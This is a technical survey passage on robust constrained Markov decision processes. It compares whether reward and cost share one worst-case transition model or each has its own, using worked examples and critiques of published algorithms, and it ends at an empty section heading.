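# Shared and separate adversaries for reward and cost in robust constrained Markov decision processes

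## What is a constrained decision problem with an uncertain model?

In a robust constrained Markov decision process, a policy must earn as much reward as possible while keeping a cost below a limit, but the decision-maker knows only that the true transition model lies in some set. Russel, Benosman and Van Baar (2020), in *Robust Constrained-MDPs*, motivate the problem with controllers that engineers train in a simulator, which is always somewhat wrong, and then run on a real machine. The usual precaution is to plan for the worst model in the set, but the model that most reduces reward may not increase cost. Whoever formulates the problem must therefore decide whether one adversary, an imagined opponent, picks a single model for both reward and cost, or whether each has its own adversary.

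### The problem with one known model

A Markov decision process (MDP) has finite sets of states and actions. At each step the decision-maker sees the current state s, chooses an action a, collects a reward r(s,a) and moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′|s,a). Together, these probabilities form the transition model P. A constrained MDP adds a cost c(s,a) and a limit d on its total. Varagapriya (2025), in *Transition Uncertainties in Constrained Markov Decision Models*, gives the example of a factory owner who decides each month whether to repair a machine and wants to run it cheaply without letting the opportunity cost pass a threshold.

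A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. A stationary policy looks only at the current state. A randomised policy assigns probabilities π(a|s) to the actions, whereas a deterministic one always takes the same action in the same state. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 and a fixed distribution p₀ over starting states, the discounted reward and cost of a policy are

V(π,P) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ,aₜ) ]

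C(π,P) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ,aₜ) ]

and the constrained problem is to maximise V(π,P) over policies subject to C(π,P) ≤ d. Russel and colleagues and Varagapriya minimise a main cost where this problem maximises a reward. Changing the sign of that cost gives the same problem.

### The set of plausible models

In practice the decision-maker estimates P from data, and the estimate has errors. The uncertainty set U collects every transition model that remains plausible given the data. A common choice is a ball around the estimated model P̂, with one radius for each state-action pair:

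Uₛₐ = { p : ‖p − P̂(·|s,a)‖₁ ≤ α(s,a) }

α(s,a) = √( (2/n(s,a)) · ln(2^S · S · A / δ) )

The variable p ranges over probability distributions on next states, the L1 distance ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences between two distributions, n(s,a) counts the observations of the pair, and S and A are the numbers of states and actions. The radius comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an observed frequency is likely to be from the true probability. The L1 error equals twice the largest error in the probability of any group of next states. There are 2^S such groups, so the proof applies the inequality to each group and adds up the chances of failure. Doing the same over all S·A pairs gives the guarantee in *Robust Lagrangian and Adversarial Policy Gradient for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Bossens, 2023) that the true model lies in U with probability at least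 1 − δ.

With five states, two actions, δ = 0.05 and 100 observations per pair, the radius is about 0.42. Moving probability from one next state to another counts twice in the L1 distance, so a plausible model can shift about 21 percentage points of probability. With 100 states and the other values unchanged, the radius is about 1.25 and the shift can reach 62 points. Russel and colleagues use the same radius, but they call δ the confidence level and set it to 0.9 in their experiments. Taken literally, this setting guarantees only 10% coverage, although the real coverage is probably much higher because Hoeffding bounds are loose.

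An example with the L1 ball shows how the worst model for reward can differ from the worst model for cost. Suppose a state-action pair leads to three next states with estimated probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Their future rewards are 10, 4 and 0, and their future costs are 1, 6 and 0, so the estimate gives an expected future reward of 6.2 and an expected future cost of 2.3. If the radius is 0.4 and the future values are fixed, up to 0.2 of the probability can move. The worst shift for reward moves 0.2 from the first state to the third, which lowers reward to 4.2 and cost to 2.1. The worst shift for cost moves 0.2 from the third state to the second, which raises cost to 3.5 and reward to 7.0. Bossens defines the worst model by its reward and then remarks that one could equally define it by its cost, but in this example the first definition picks a model with lower reward and cost than the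 estimate, while the second picks one with higher reward and cost.

An uncertainty set can also tie different parts of the model together, and this matters a great deal for computation. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, distinguishes two kinds of independence:

- A set is rectangular by state (s-rectangular) if U is a product of sets Uₛ, one per state. The adversary then picks the transitions out of each state without regard to its picks elsewhere.
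- A set is rectangular by state and action (sa-rectangular) if U is a product of sets Uₛₐ, one per state-action pair. The adversary then has a free choice for every pair.

The Hoeffding set is sa-rectangular because each state-action pair has its own ball. A set is not rectangular in either sense if one unknown number, such as the friction of a floor, determines the transitions out of several states.

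Model uncertainty also changes which policies are worth considering. When the model is known, nothing is lost by considering only stationary policies, a result Varagapriya takes from Eitan Altman's textbook on constrained MDPs. When the model is uncertain, stationary policies can do much worse than policies with memory, which can learn which model applies. One of Grand-Clément's examples has two actions and two plausible models. Under one model, the first action leads to the good state and the second to the bad state; under the other, the effects are reversed. The best stationary policy picks an action at random with equal probability at every step, whereas a policy with memory can do this once, observe the resulting state and choose the correct action from then on. At γ = 0.9, their worst-case rewards are about 2.4 and 4.3 respectively. Most work on robust constrained MDPs nevertheless considers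 only stationary randomised policies. Varagapriya gives tractability as the reason for doing so and acknowledges the loss.

### The robust Bellman equation

Leave the cost aside for a moment and consider one reward function. The aim is a policy with the highest worst-case reward, the minimum of V(π,P) over P in U. If U is s-rectangular, compact and convex, the values v(s) of the best policy solve the robust Bellman equation:

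v(s) = max over π(·|s) of min over Pₛ in Uₛ of Σₐ π(a|s) [ r(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) v(s′) ]

The value of a state is the most the decision-maker can guarantee by choosing action probabilities there, given that the adversary then picks the worst transitions out of that state and that later states are worth v. Repeatedly applying the right-hand side to any initial guess for v converges to the solution, because each application multiplies the largest error by at most γ.

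This convergence does not need rectangularity. Grand-Clément shows that the equation has a unique solution for any compact set. But rectangularity ensures that the solution is the true worst-case reward. The equation lets the adversary minimise separately at every state, and in a rectangular set those separate minimisers combine into one model that belongs to U. For a fixed policy, the adversary then faces an ordinary MDP whose actions at state s are the members of Uₛ. Without rectangularity, the combined model may lie outside U. The equation then gives the adversary more freedom than U allows, and its solution is only a lower bound on the true worst-case reward.

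Computation is also harder without rectangularity. Grand-Clément proves, adapting earlier work, that for a general convex set of models, even evaluating the worst case of one fixed policy is NP-hard. The proof encodes the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which asks whether a graph has a closed route through every vertex exactly once. The plausible models are random walks along the edges of the graph. Each visit to the starting vertex gives a reward of 1, so the adversary tries to delay the return. It can achieve the longest possible delay exactly when such a route exists. The construction also requires the probabilities into each vertex to sum to one, which links the transitions out of different states.

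For an sa-rectangular set the equation becomes simpler:

v(s) = maxₐ [ r(s,a) + γ · min over p in Uₛₐ of Σₛ′ p(s′) v(s′) ]

A deterministic policy is then enough, and the set need not be convex. With L1 balls, the inner minimum is found as in the three-state example, by sorting the next states by value and moving probability from the best ones to the worst. Bossens cites an algorithm that does this in time proportional to S log S. Under s-rectangularity, the adversary must choose the transitions for all actions at a state together, and the decision-maker may gain by randomizing between actions. In a two-state example by Grand-Clément with γ = 1/2, the best policy is to play the first action with probability √3 − 1 (about 0.73).

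The same reasoning gives the worst-case cost of a fixed policy, with c in place of r and a maximum in place of the minimum. But it does not give a way to impose the limit d. A limit on the total cost from the start connects the decisions in all states, so the decision-maker can no longer optimise state by state.

### The Lagrangian and the duality gap

Lagrangian methods deal with the limit by putting a price on it. Return to a single known model P. For a multiplier λ ≥ 0, the Lagrangian is

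L(π,λ) = V(π,P) − λ (C(π,P) − d)

Apart from the constant λd, the Lagrangian L(π,λ) is the discounted reward of an ordinary MDP with reward r − λc at each step, so we can maximize it using the Bellman equation. Let D(λ) be the largest value of L(π,λ) over all policies. Any policy that satisfies the constraint has C(π,P) − d ≤ 0, so its Lagrangian is at least its reward. Therefore, D(λ) is at least the best reward under the constraint for every λ ≥ 0. This result is called weak duality, and it requires no assumptions about the model or the policies.

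The dual problem is to minimise D(λ) over λ ≥ 0, which gives the tightest of these bounds. It is convex and has one variable per constraint, however many states there are. The duality gap is the amount by which the dual optimum exceeds the constrained optimum, and strong duality means that this gap is zero. (Grand-Clément also uses "strong duality" for a separate result about swapping the order of policy and adversary in a robust MDP without constraints.) Proofs of strong duality often assume Slater's condition, which requires a policy with C(π,P) strictly below d.

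In a problem with a single decision, suppose a fast action earns 10 and costs 4, a slow action earns 4 and costs 1, and the cost limit is 2. Slater's condition holds because the slow action costs less than the limit. The fast action has Lagrangian 10 − 2λ and the slow action 4 + λ. The larger of the two is smallest at λ = 2, where both equal 6, so the best dual bound is 6. A policy that takes the fast action with probability 1/3 and the slow action otherwise costs exactly 2 and earns 6, so the duality gap is zero. If the decision-maker may only use deterministic policies, only the slow action is feasible. It earns 4 and the dual bound is still 6, so the gap is 2.

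### Why the gap is zero when the model is known

It is not obvious that the gap is still zero in problems with many steps, because V(π,P) is not concave in the policy. Grand-Clément gives a small example. From the start, the first action leads to room 1 and the second to room 2. In room 1 the first action leads to the goal, in room 2 the second action does, and the wrong action in either room leads to a dead end. A policy that always takes the first action reaches the goal, and so does one that always takes the second. The policy halfway between them tosses a coin in every state and reaches a dead end half of the time.

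The way around this is to describe a policy by where it spends its time. Its occupancy measure is the table of discounted visit frequencies,

μ(s,a) = Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

and in terms of these frequencies both totals are simple sums: V = Σ μ(s,a) r(s,a) and C = Σ μ(s,a) c(s,a). Some papers multiply everything by 1 − γ so that the frequencies add up to one. A non-negative table μ is the occupancy measure of some policy exactly when the flow into each state s′ equals the time spent there:

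Σₐ μ(s′,a) = p₀(s′) + γ Σₛ,ₐ P(s′|s,a) μ(s,a)

These equations are linear in μ, so the tables that satisfy them form a convex set. Setting π(a|s) = μ(s,a) / Σ_b μ(s,b) recovers a stationary policy from any such table. (In states that the policy never visits, the choice of action is arbitrary.) In the example with the rooms, averaging the two occupancy measures yields a policy that tosses a coin at the start and then takes the correct action in whichever room it enters, so it always reaches the goal.

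The constrained problem is now a linear program that maximises Σ μr subject to Σ μc ≤ d and the flow equations. With finitely many states and actions, the duality gap is zero by linear programming duality if some policy meets the limit. Slater's condition is not necessary here, as *Stochastic dominance-constrained Markov decision processes* (2012) notes for a related problem with linear constraints. Many papers still assume it. For instance, *A Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Long-Term Constraints* (2023) states strong duality under Slater's condition and credits the result to Altman.

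Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, extend the result to continuous states and actions, assuming bounded rewards and Slater's condition. Their argument uses w(d), the best reward achievable under the limit d. If we average the occupancy measures of the best policies for two different limits, some policy has the averaged measure. Its reward is the average of the two rewards, and its cost is at most the average of the two limits. So w is concave, and Slater's condition ensures that some line with a finite slope touches its graph at d and lies on or above it everywhere else. With that slope as the multiplier λ, no policy has a Lagrangian above w(d), so by weak duality the gap is zero. In the fast-and-slow example, w rises by 2 for each extra unit of limit, which is the multiplier found there.

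The averaging step needs randomised policies because the set of occupancy measures is generally not convex when only deterministic policies are allowed. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) notes this non-convexity and uses a different argument to prove a zero duality gap for certain continuous problems.

It also needs a single model. The probabilities P appear in the flow equations, so each plausible model has its own set of occupancy measures, and the same policy has different visit frequencies under each model. Grand-Clément gives this as his reason for not using visit frequencies when transitions are uncertain. Without them, the proof of strong duality no longer works.

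## In what ways can reward and cost share an adversary?

Papers on robust constrained MDPs use four ways of choosing the models for reward and cost, and in some papers the problem used for training differs from the one stated.

### Four formulations

For a policy π, let P_V be the reward-worst model, which minimises V(π,P) over the uncertainty set U, and let P_C be the cost-worst model, which maximises C(π,P). Both depend on the policy, so "one model" always means one model per policy. The four formulations are:

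- **Separate adversaries:** maximise min over P of V(π,P), subject to max over P of C(π,P) ≤ d.
- **Reward-worst model for both:** maximise V(π,P_V), subject to C(π,P_V) ≤ d.
- **Cost-worst model for both:** maximise V(π,P_C), subject to C(π,P_C) ≤ d.
- **Shared Lagrangian:** for a given multiplier λ ≥ 0, maximise min over P of [ V(π,P) − λ(C(π,P) − d) ].

With several costs, the separate formulation has one adversary for reward and one for each cost. The shared Lagrangian still uses a single model, and each cost has its own multiplier.

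The earlier three-state example, with future rewards 10, 4 and 0 and future costs 1, 6 and 0, shows how differently the formulations can evaluate a single policy. Suppose the policy's total reward and cost are the expected future reward and cost, and the cost limit is 3.

| Formulation | Next-state probabilities | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate adversaries | (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) for reward, (0.5, 0.5, 0) for cost | 4.2 | 3.5 |
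| Reward-worst model for both | (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| Cost-worst model for both | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 7.0 | 3.5 |
| Shared Lagrangian, λ = 1 | (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) | 5.0 | 3.3 |

The policy meets the limit at the reward-worst model and breaks it at the cost-worst model. With λ = 1, the shared Lagrangian selects neither model. The adversary scores each next state by its future reward minus λ times its future cost. The scores are 9, −2 and 0, so the adversary moves probability from the first state to the second. The term λd is the same for every model, so it does not affect the ranking. For λ below 2/3, the third state ranks lowest and the adversary picks the reward-worst model. For λ above 10, the third state ranks highest, so the adversary takes probability from it and picks the cost-worst model.

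Two of the shared formulations each differ from the separate problem in only the constraint or only the objective. Using the reward-worst model for both reward and cost gives every policy the same reward as separate adversaries do, but the cost checked against the limit may be lower than the worst case. If the cost-worst model is used for both, the same policies are allowed as with separate adversaries, but the reward used to rank them may be higher than the worst case. The best value under either formulation is therefore at least as high as with separate adversaries.

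### Ties between worst models

A policy can have several reward-worst models, in which case "the cost at the reward-worst model" has no definite value. If the future rewards in the example are changed to 10, 0 and 0, the adversary lowers the expected reward from 5 to 3 by taking 0.2 from the probability of the first state. The reward is the same however the adversary divides this 0.2 between the other two states, but the cost is 2.1 if all of it goes to the third state and 3.3 if all of it goes to the second. With a cost limit of 3, the definition therefore does not determine whether the policy is allowed. These ties arise whenever uncertain transitions lead to states with equal future reward but unequal future cost, such as two equally long corridors, one of them crowded.

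A formulation could require the limit to hold at every reward-worst model, or at just one of them. Either rule removes the ambiguity, but the cost still jumps. If the second state is worth slightly more than the third, the adversary sends all the probability to the third and the cost is 2.1, but if it is worth slightly less, the cost is 3.3. A tiny change in the policy can cause this switch and make an allowed policy forbidden. Under the stricter rule there may be no best policy, because the allowed policies can approach a reward that none of them attains.

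Ties cause fewer problems when the model with the highest cost is used to evaluate both reward and cost. All tied models have the same cost, so the set of allowed policies is well defined, and only the reward used to rank them is ambiguous. Separate adversaries and the shared Lagrangian avoid this ambiguity because they use only the minimum or maximum value, which is the same whichever model attains it.

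But an algorithm that uses the cost at the shared model can still face a tie. In the original example with λ = 2/3, two models give the same Lagrangian value of 4.8, but their costs are 2.1 and 3.3. With a cost limit of 3, the algorithm would lower the multiplier if it used the first model and raise it if it used the second.

### From two models to one in Russel and colleagues

Russel and colleagues start with separate adversaries. They define a worst-case value for the main objective and another for the constraint cost, each with its own optimisation over the uncertainty set. (They require the cost to be strictly below the limit, a detail that makes no difference here.) Their Lagrangian is the separate Lagrangian:

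min over P of V(π,P) − λ( max over P of C(π,P) − d )

Next they derive the policy gradient, the direction in which to change the policy's parameters θ. Let G and H be the discounted reward and cost of a simulated trajectory. In the sign convention used here, their gradient is

E under P_V of [ G · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ) ] − λ · E under P_C of [ H · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ) ]

Estimating this gradient requires trajectories from two models. Russel and colleagues argue that the two kinds of cost are "coupled together in reality", so the two trajectories would not diverge. They conclude that one may evaluate both expectations under either the reward-worst or the cost-worst model, depending on which quantity matters more.

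The conclusion does not follow from the premise, although a real machine does follow one transition model and each run does produce both a reward and a cost. Separate worst cases are two bounds, and both hold under whichever model is true. In the example, every plausible model gives a reward of at least 4.2 and a cost of at most 3.5, although no single model gives exactly both values. Replacing the two models with one therefore changes the problem into one of the two formulations that use either the reward-worst or the cost-worst model for both reward and cost.

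The replacement also weakens the justification for the gradient. The worst model may change when the policy changes, and Russel and colleagues drop the term for this effect without comment. This is usually harmless for a quantity evaluated at its own worst model. That model already minimises or maximises the quantity, so if it is unique, a small shift in it has no first-order effect (the envelope theorem). The reward-worst model, however, neither minimises nor maximises the cost, so a shift in it can change the cost to first order. With L1 balls, the reward-worst model usually stays fixed under small policy changes and then jumps when two next states swap places in the ranking. The gradient formula does not account for this jump, which is the one described above for ties.

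Their algorithm settles which model the multiplier depends on. In each round it does the following:

1. It simulates a trajectory with the current policy. After each action it computes the worst distribution over next states from the main objective alone and draws the next state from that distribution.
2. It records the objective and the constraint cost along this one trajectory and adds up the discounted totals.
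3. It changes the policy parameters using a weighted sum of the two totals, with weight λ on the constraint cost.
4. It changes λ by a small step times the trajectory's constraint cost minus the limit.

The algorithm therefore updates the multiplier λ using the cost at the reward-worst model, although the formula that Russel and colleagues derive for this update uses the cost at the cost-worst model. In the three-state example, the two can move λ in opposite directions. With a limit of 3, the derived formula gives 3.5 − 3 = 0.5 and raises λ, whereas the algorithm computes 2.1 − 3 = −0.9 and lowers λ even though the worst-case cost is still above the limit.

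This reading assumes that the printed algorithm contains sign errors. Russel and colleagues minimise their main objective, so the worst distribution should maximise it, but the listing takes a minimum. The listing also adds the policy gradient, which a minimiser should subtract. Both signs would be right if the objective were a reward, but then the constraint cost should enter the policy update with a minus sign, and it enters with a plus. Under any consistent reading of the signs, the multiplier does not respond to the cost-worst model, because the constraint cost plays no part in choosing the next state.

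### The shared Lagrangian in Bossens

Bossens evaluates both reward and cost at the model that is worst for reward, and he attributes this definition to Russel and colleagues. The definition matches their algorithm, but the problem they first state has separate adversaries, with the constraint evaluated at its own worst case. Bossens does not mention this difference.

He objects that their method protects against a bad model for reward or a bad model for cost, while the policy is trained to maximise a combination of the two. He therefore has the adversary minimise that combination. This requires only a small change to the calculation for L1 balls, which is to sort the next states by estimated V − λC instead of estimated V. The policy and multiplier updates keep their form, but both now use trajectories from the new model. As λ rises during training, the adversary gives more weight to cost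 relative to reward, as in the example with thresholds at 2/3 and 10.

Bossens also proposes a version in which the adversary is a neural network. The network starts from the estimated model and learns by gradient descent to lower the policy's Lagrangian. A second multiplier penalises it for leaving the L1 balls. Bossens uses the same penalty multiplier for every state-action pair so that the method can scale to large problems. As a result, the network may leave some of the balls during training, though he reports that it stays inside them in practice. The multiplier for the cost limit then responds to the cost under a learned approximation of the shared worst model.

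Training can use more than one model. Bossens describes an earlier objective called R3C, which combines the worst value and the worst constraint cost over several simulators with different physical parameters. Each simulator runs for one step from the current state, and the worst simulator for reward can differ from the worst for cost. He sees a drawback in that the number of simulators must stay small, for example four, so they cover far fewer possibilities than an L1 ball.

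### A change of definition in Bossens and Nitanda

The problem statement in *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Bossens and Nitanda, 2025) changes between versions. An early version puts the constraint under the same model as the objective. The version published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* uses separate adversaries, giving the objective and each constraint cost its own worst-case model. There, Bossens and Nitanda point out that these worst-case models usually differ, so the problem as a whole does not correspond to any single plausible model. They also note that in practice researchers often take the worst case of the main objective only, which ignores the constraint costs.

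This change does not extend to the training method. In both versions, the policy and an adversarial transition model optimise the same Lagrangian in opposite directions. Bossens and Nitanda now present this as "a related problem" and give two practical reasons for it. It needs only one simulator, and it lets the optimisation concentrate on constraint costs when the policy violates the constraints and on the main objective otherwise.

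How closely the two problems are related depends on when λ is chosen. Translated into rewards and a limit d, the objective they write down is

max over π of min over P in U and λ ≥ 0 of [ V(π,P) − λ(C(π,P) − d) ]

If a policy exceeds the limit under some plausible model, the value is minus infinity, because λ can be raised without bound under that model. If the policy respects the limit under every plausible model, the minimum is at λ = 0 and the value is the worst-case reward. Maximising over policies is therefore exactly equivalent to the problem with separate adversaries, even though each evaluation of the bracket uses only one model.

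This equivalence fails once λ has an upper bound, which Bossens and Nitanda assume in their analysis. With a bound B, the adversary can subtract at most B for each unit of cost above the limit. If B = 2 in the three-state example, the model with reward 5.0 and cost 3.3 exceeds the limit by 0.3, so its value is 5.0 − 0.6 = 4.4. The reward-worst model has a value of 4.2 and no penalty, so the adversary chooses it, and the policy receives the same value it would have without a cost limit. In this example, the violation affects the value only if B is above about 2.7.

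The algorithm also differs from the formula by holding λ fixed while it improves the adversary and the policy, instead of choosing a new λ for each policy. It then adjusts λ according to the cost under the adversary's current model. Within each round, the policy's objective is the shared Lagrangian, with λ as a fixed weight on the cost. Whether the two procedures lead to the same policy depends on duality, that is, on whether the policy and λ can be chosen in either order.

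### Other recent problem statements

Several other papers state the problem with a separate worst case for the constraint. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch* seeks the policy with the highest worst-case reward among those that satisfy the constraint for every model in the uncertainty set. This is the separate-adversary problem, and the paper allows continuous state spaces.

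In *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees*, Ganguly, Panaganti and colleagues seek a policy that maximises reward and satisfies the constraint "against the worst possible stochastic model". The natural reading is that the constraint must hold in its own worst case, though the singular "model" could suggest a shared adversary. They reject primal-dual methods, which update the policy and the multiplier in turn, because strong duality does not hold. In *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning Without Strong Duality*, Ma (2025) also does not rely on strong duality and judges policies by "worst-case safety constraints".

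The table compares each paper's stated problem with its training method and main claim. In the first three papers, the policy trains against one model at a time.

| Work | Stated problem | How the policy is trained | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russel and colleagues | Separate adversaries | On the reward-worst model | Convergence to a local saddle point by standard arguments |
| Bossens | Reward-worst model for both, with the cost-worst model as an option | On the model that minimises V − λC, or a learned approximation | Gradient formulas for the policy and the adversary |
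| Bossens and Nitanda | Same model for both in an early version, separate adversaries in the published one | On the shared Lagrangian | A convergence rate when values are estimated from samples |
| *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch* | Separate adversaries | In small policy steps, with a projection to restore the constraint | Bounds on the violation under any plausible model and on the change in worst-case reward |
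| Ganguly and colleagues | Reward and constraint in the worst case | Without a primal-dual method | A bound on the number of iterations |
| Ma | Worst-case safety constraints | Without relying on strong duality | Robust and safe performance in a grid world |

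## Which formulation guarantees the constraint for every plausible model?

Two of the four formulations guarantee that the cost stays within the limit under every plausible model: separate adversaries, and the cost-worst model for both reward and cost. Only separate adversaries also guarantee a minimum reward. They can guarantee both because the reward and cost bounds hold together under every model exactly when each bound holds under every model on its own.

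### Splitting the claim

Suppose an engineer wants to promise that a policy π earns at least t and costs at most d, whichever model in the uncertainty set U turns out to be true:

for every P in U: V(π,P) ≥ t and C(π,P) ≤ d

Every model satisfies both conditions exactly when every model satisfies the first and every model satisfies the second. The promise is therefore equivalent to two separate promises:

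(for every P in U: V(π,P) ≥ t) and (for every P in U: C(π,P) ≤ d)

The first holds when the minimum of V over U is at least t, and the second holds when the maximum of C over U is at most d. For a given policy, the largest t that the engineer can promise is the minimum of V. The problem with separate adversaries is to find the policy with the largest such t among those whose maximum cost is at most d.

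This step uses no property of Markov decision processes. It works for any number of costs and for uncertainty sets that are not rectangular. Without rectangularity, the robust Bellman equation gives only a lower bound on the worst-case reward and an upper bound on the worst-case cost, so the engineer's guarantees still hold but are weaker than they could be.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch* and *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (2024) both seek a policy that satisfies its constraints in the worst case across a set of environments. For a single objective, *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) notes that a policy with the best worst-case value achieves at least that value under any admissible model. Considering each objective separately shows that several such guarantees can be given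 together.

The formulation that evaluates both reward and cost under the cost-worst model guarantees only the cost bound, and the one that uses the reward-worst model for both guarantees only the reward bound.

### Constraint-by-constraint uncertainty

Robust optimisation has an older result of the same kind. In *Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski study hard constraints, which a solution must satisfy whatever the data turn out to be. One of their examples is a chemical plant that splits raw materials into components and then recombines them. The plant cannot use more of a component than the splitting produced, however uncertain the yield was.

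In a robust problem with linear constraints, a vector x must satisfy Ax ≥ b for every (A,b) in an uncertainty set. Each row of (A,b) belongs to one constraint, and the rows may depend on each other. Let Uᵢ be the set of all values that row i takes in the uncertainty set. Then x is acceptable exactly when, for each i, it satisfies constraint i for every value in Uᵢ. Replacing the original set with the product of the sets Uᵢ, in which the rows vary independently, therefore doesn't change which vectors x are acceptable.

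The reward can be treated as one more constraint. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski point out that adding a variable t moves an uncertain objective into the constraints, as in the engineer's promise V(π,P) ≥ t. For convex problems in general, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (1998) optimise the worst-case objective subject to constraints that hold for every value of the data, which is the same structure as separate adversaries.

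In a robust constrained MDP, the reward bound and the cost bound depend on the same transition model P. Suppose we instead use a model P₁ for the reward and a model P₂ for the cost, and let each range over all of U. This adds many pairs with P₁ ≠ P₂ that cannot occur in reality, but the same policies satisfy both bounds with the same t, because each bound already had to hold for every model in U. Two adversaries that attack one bound each are therefore equivalent to one adversary that may attack either bound.

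This works only if we keep the two bounds separate. If we add reward and cost in one expression, as a Lagrangian does, two separate adversaries can choose a pair with P₁ ≠ P₂ that gives a lower total than any single model a shared adversary could choose.

A small linear program by Ben-Tal and Nemirovski shows what a decision-maker gives up by having to choose before learning the data. Two unknown coefficients a and b each lie between 1/2 and 3/2, and they always sum to 2. The task is to find non-negative numbers x₁ and x₂ that sum to 1 and satisfy

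a·x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1

x₁ + b·x₂ ≥ 1

No fixed choice of x₁ and x₂ works for all plausible values of a and b. Any positive x₁ breaks the first constraint when a = 1/2, and any positive x₂ breaks the second when b = 1/2. These two cases never occur together, because a and b sum to 2, but a fixed choice must satisfy the constraints in both. If a and b are known, x₁ = 1 works when a is at least 1, and x₂ = 1 works otherwise.

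### Several bounds at once in interval MDPs

Research on formal verification uses the same definition. In *Multi-objective Robust Strategy Synthesis for Interval Markov Decision Processes*, Hahn, Hashemi and colleagues (2017) study MDPs in which each transition probability lies in a known interval, and they call the adversary "nature". A requirement is a bound on the probability of reaching a target or on an expected total. A policy meets a lower bound if the minimum of that quantity over all natures satisfies the bound, and an upper bound if the maximum does. It meets a list of requirements if it meets each one, so each requirement has its own worst nature.

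In one case study, a robot with noisy motion must reach a target without hitting obstacles. Under one set of requirements, it must reach the target with probability at least 0.95 and travel an expected distance of at most 50. The resulting policy takes a long route through open space. A second set lowers the required probability to 0.66 and the distance limit to 25, and the resulting policy sends the robot through a narrow passage.

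The algorithm Hahn and colleagues published does not follow their definition. It combines the objectives into a weighted sum, finds the worst nature for that sum, and evaluates every objective under that one nature. Hahn and colleagues state that, for a fixed policy, the worst case of a weighted sum equals the weighted sum of the worst cases, but this is true only if a single nature is worst for every objective with a positive weight.

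In the three-state example, with equal weights on reward and on the negative of cost, the worst shared model gives a reward of 5.0 and a cost of 3.3, a difference of 1.7. The separate worst cases are a reward of 4.2 and a cost of 3.5, a difference of 0.7. As printed, the algorithm would record the first pair and confirm that the policy meets the requirements "reward at least 5.0, cost at most 3.3", although it meets neither for every model. Hahn and colleagues also simulated the robot 500 times under each of three policies and found results consistent with the bounds, but such simulations sample the robot's actual motion, so they cannot confirm a bound over all natures.

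### A machine that needs cooling

A small example adapted from Ma shows the difference between the formulations numerically. A machine is either running (state s₀) or cooling (state s₁). Each step in s₀ earns 1 and adds 1 unit of heat. At each step in s₀, the operator tries to cool the machine with probability x, and an attempt succeeds with an unknown probability q between 0.25 and 0.75. After a successful attempt, the machine spends one step in s₁, earning nothing and adding no heat, then returns to s₀. The discount factor is 1/2, and the limit on expected discounted heat is 1.9.

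Let v₀ and v₁ be the expected discounted reward from each state. The machine moves from s₀ to s₁ with probability xq, so

v₀ = 1 + ½ [ (1 − xq) v₀ + xq v₁ ]

v₁ = ½ v₀

Substituting the second equation into the first gives v₀ = 4/(2 + xq). The machine starts in s₀, and heat accumulates exactly as reward does, so

V = C = 4/(2 + xq)

If the operator never cools the machine, its reward is 2 and its heat is also 2, which is over the heat limit. Reward is lowest at q = 0.75, where cooling succeeds most often and interrupts production most. Heat is highest at q = 0.25.

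**Separate adversaries.** The heat constraint applies at q = 0.25:

4/(2 + 0.25x) ≤ 1.9, which requires x ≥ 8/19 ≈ 0.421

More cooling only lowers the reward, so the best choice is x = 8/19. This policy's guaranteed reward is 19/11 ≈ 1.727, which it earns at q = 0.75.

The third option evaluates both reward and heat under the reward-worst model, q = 0.75. The constraint becomes 4/(2 + 0.75x) ≤ 1.9, and x = 8/57 ≈ 0.140 is enough to meet it. Reward and heat are then both 1.9 under this model. At q = 0.25, however, the same policy has a heat of 57/29 ≈ 1.966, which is above the limit of 1.9.

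**Using the cost-worst model for both** reward and cost sets q = 0.25 for each. The constraint again requires x ≥ 8/19, so the policy is the same as with separate adversaries. But its reward is also calculated at q = 0.25, which gives 1.9, although only 1.727 is guaranteed.

| Formulation | x | Reward in the formulation | Heat in the formulation | Lowest reward over all q | Highest heat over all q |
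|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate adversaries | 0.421 | 1.727 | 1.900 | 1.727 | 1.900 |
| Reward-worst model for both | 0.140 | 1.900 | 1.900 | 1.900 | 1.966 |
| Cost-worst model for both | 0.421 | 1.900 | 1.900 | 1.727 | 1.900 |

The policy in the second row breaks the heat limit under every plausible model except the one that the formulation uses to test it. Heat stays within the limit only if xq is at least 2/19, and with x = 8/57 this requires q = 0.75. At q = 0.5, the middle of the range, the policy's heat is about 1.93.

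An operator who knew q could set x = 2/(19q), which would make both the heat and the reward exactly 1.9. Both one-model formulations give this reward, but an operator who does not know q and must respect the limit can guarantee only 1.727.

In this example, the cost-worst model leads to the right policy because x is the only number to choose and the reward falls as x rises under every model. In general, it can select a policy with a lower worst-case reward. Suppose two policies satisfy the cost limit under every model. The first earns 10 at its cost-worst model and 2 at another, while the second earns 5 under every model. Evaluating both reward and cost at the cost-worst model selects the first policy, while using separate adversaries selects the second because its lowest reward is higher.

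Ma's constraint requires the expected total discounted time in s₁ to be at least ρ. The discounted times in the two states sum to 2, so a heat limit of 1.9 corresponds to ρ = 0.1, and Ma's formula for the constrained optimum then also gives 19/11. Ma's numerical example uses ρ = 1, which no policy can guarantee, because an operator who tries to cool at every opportunity secures only 2/9 when q = 0.25. The problem is feasible with ρ = 0.1.

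### What a fixed multiplier proves

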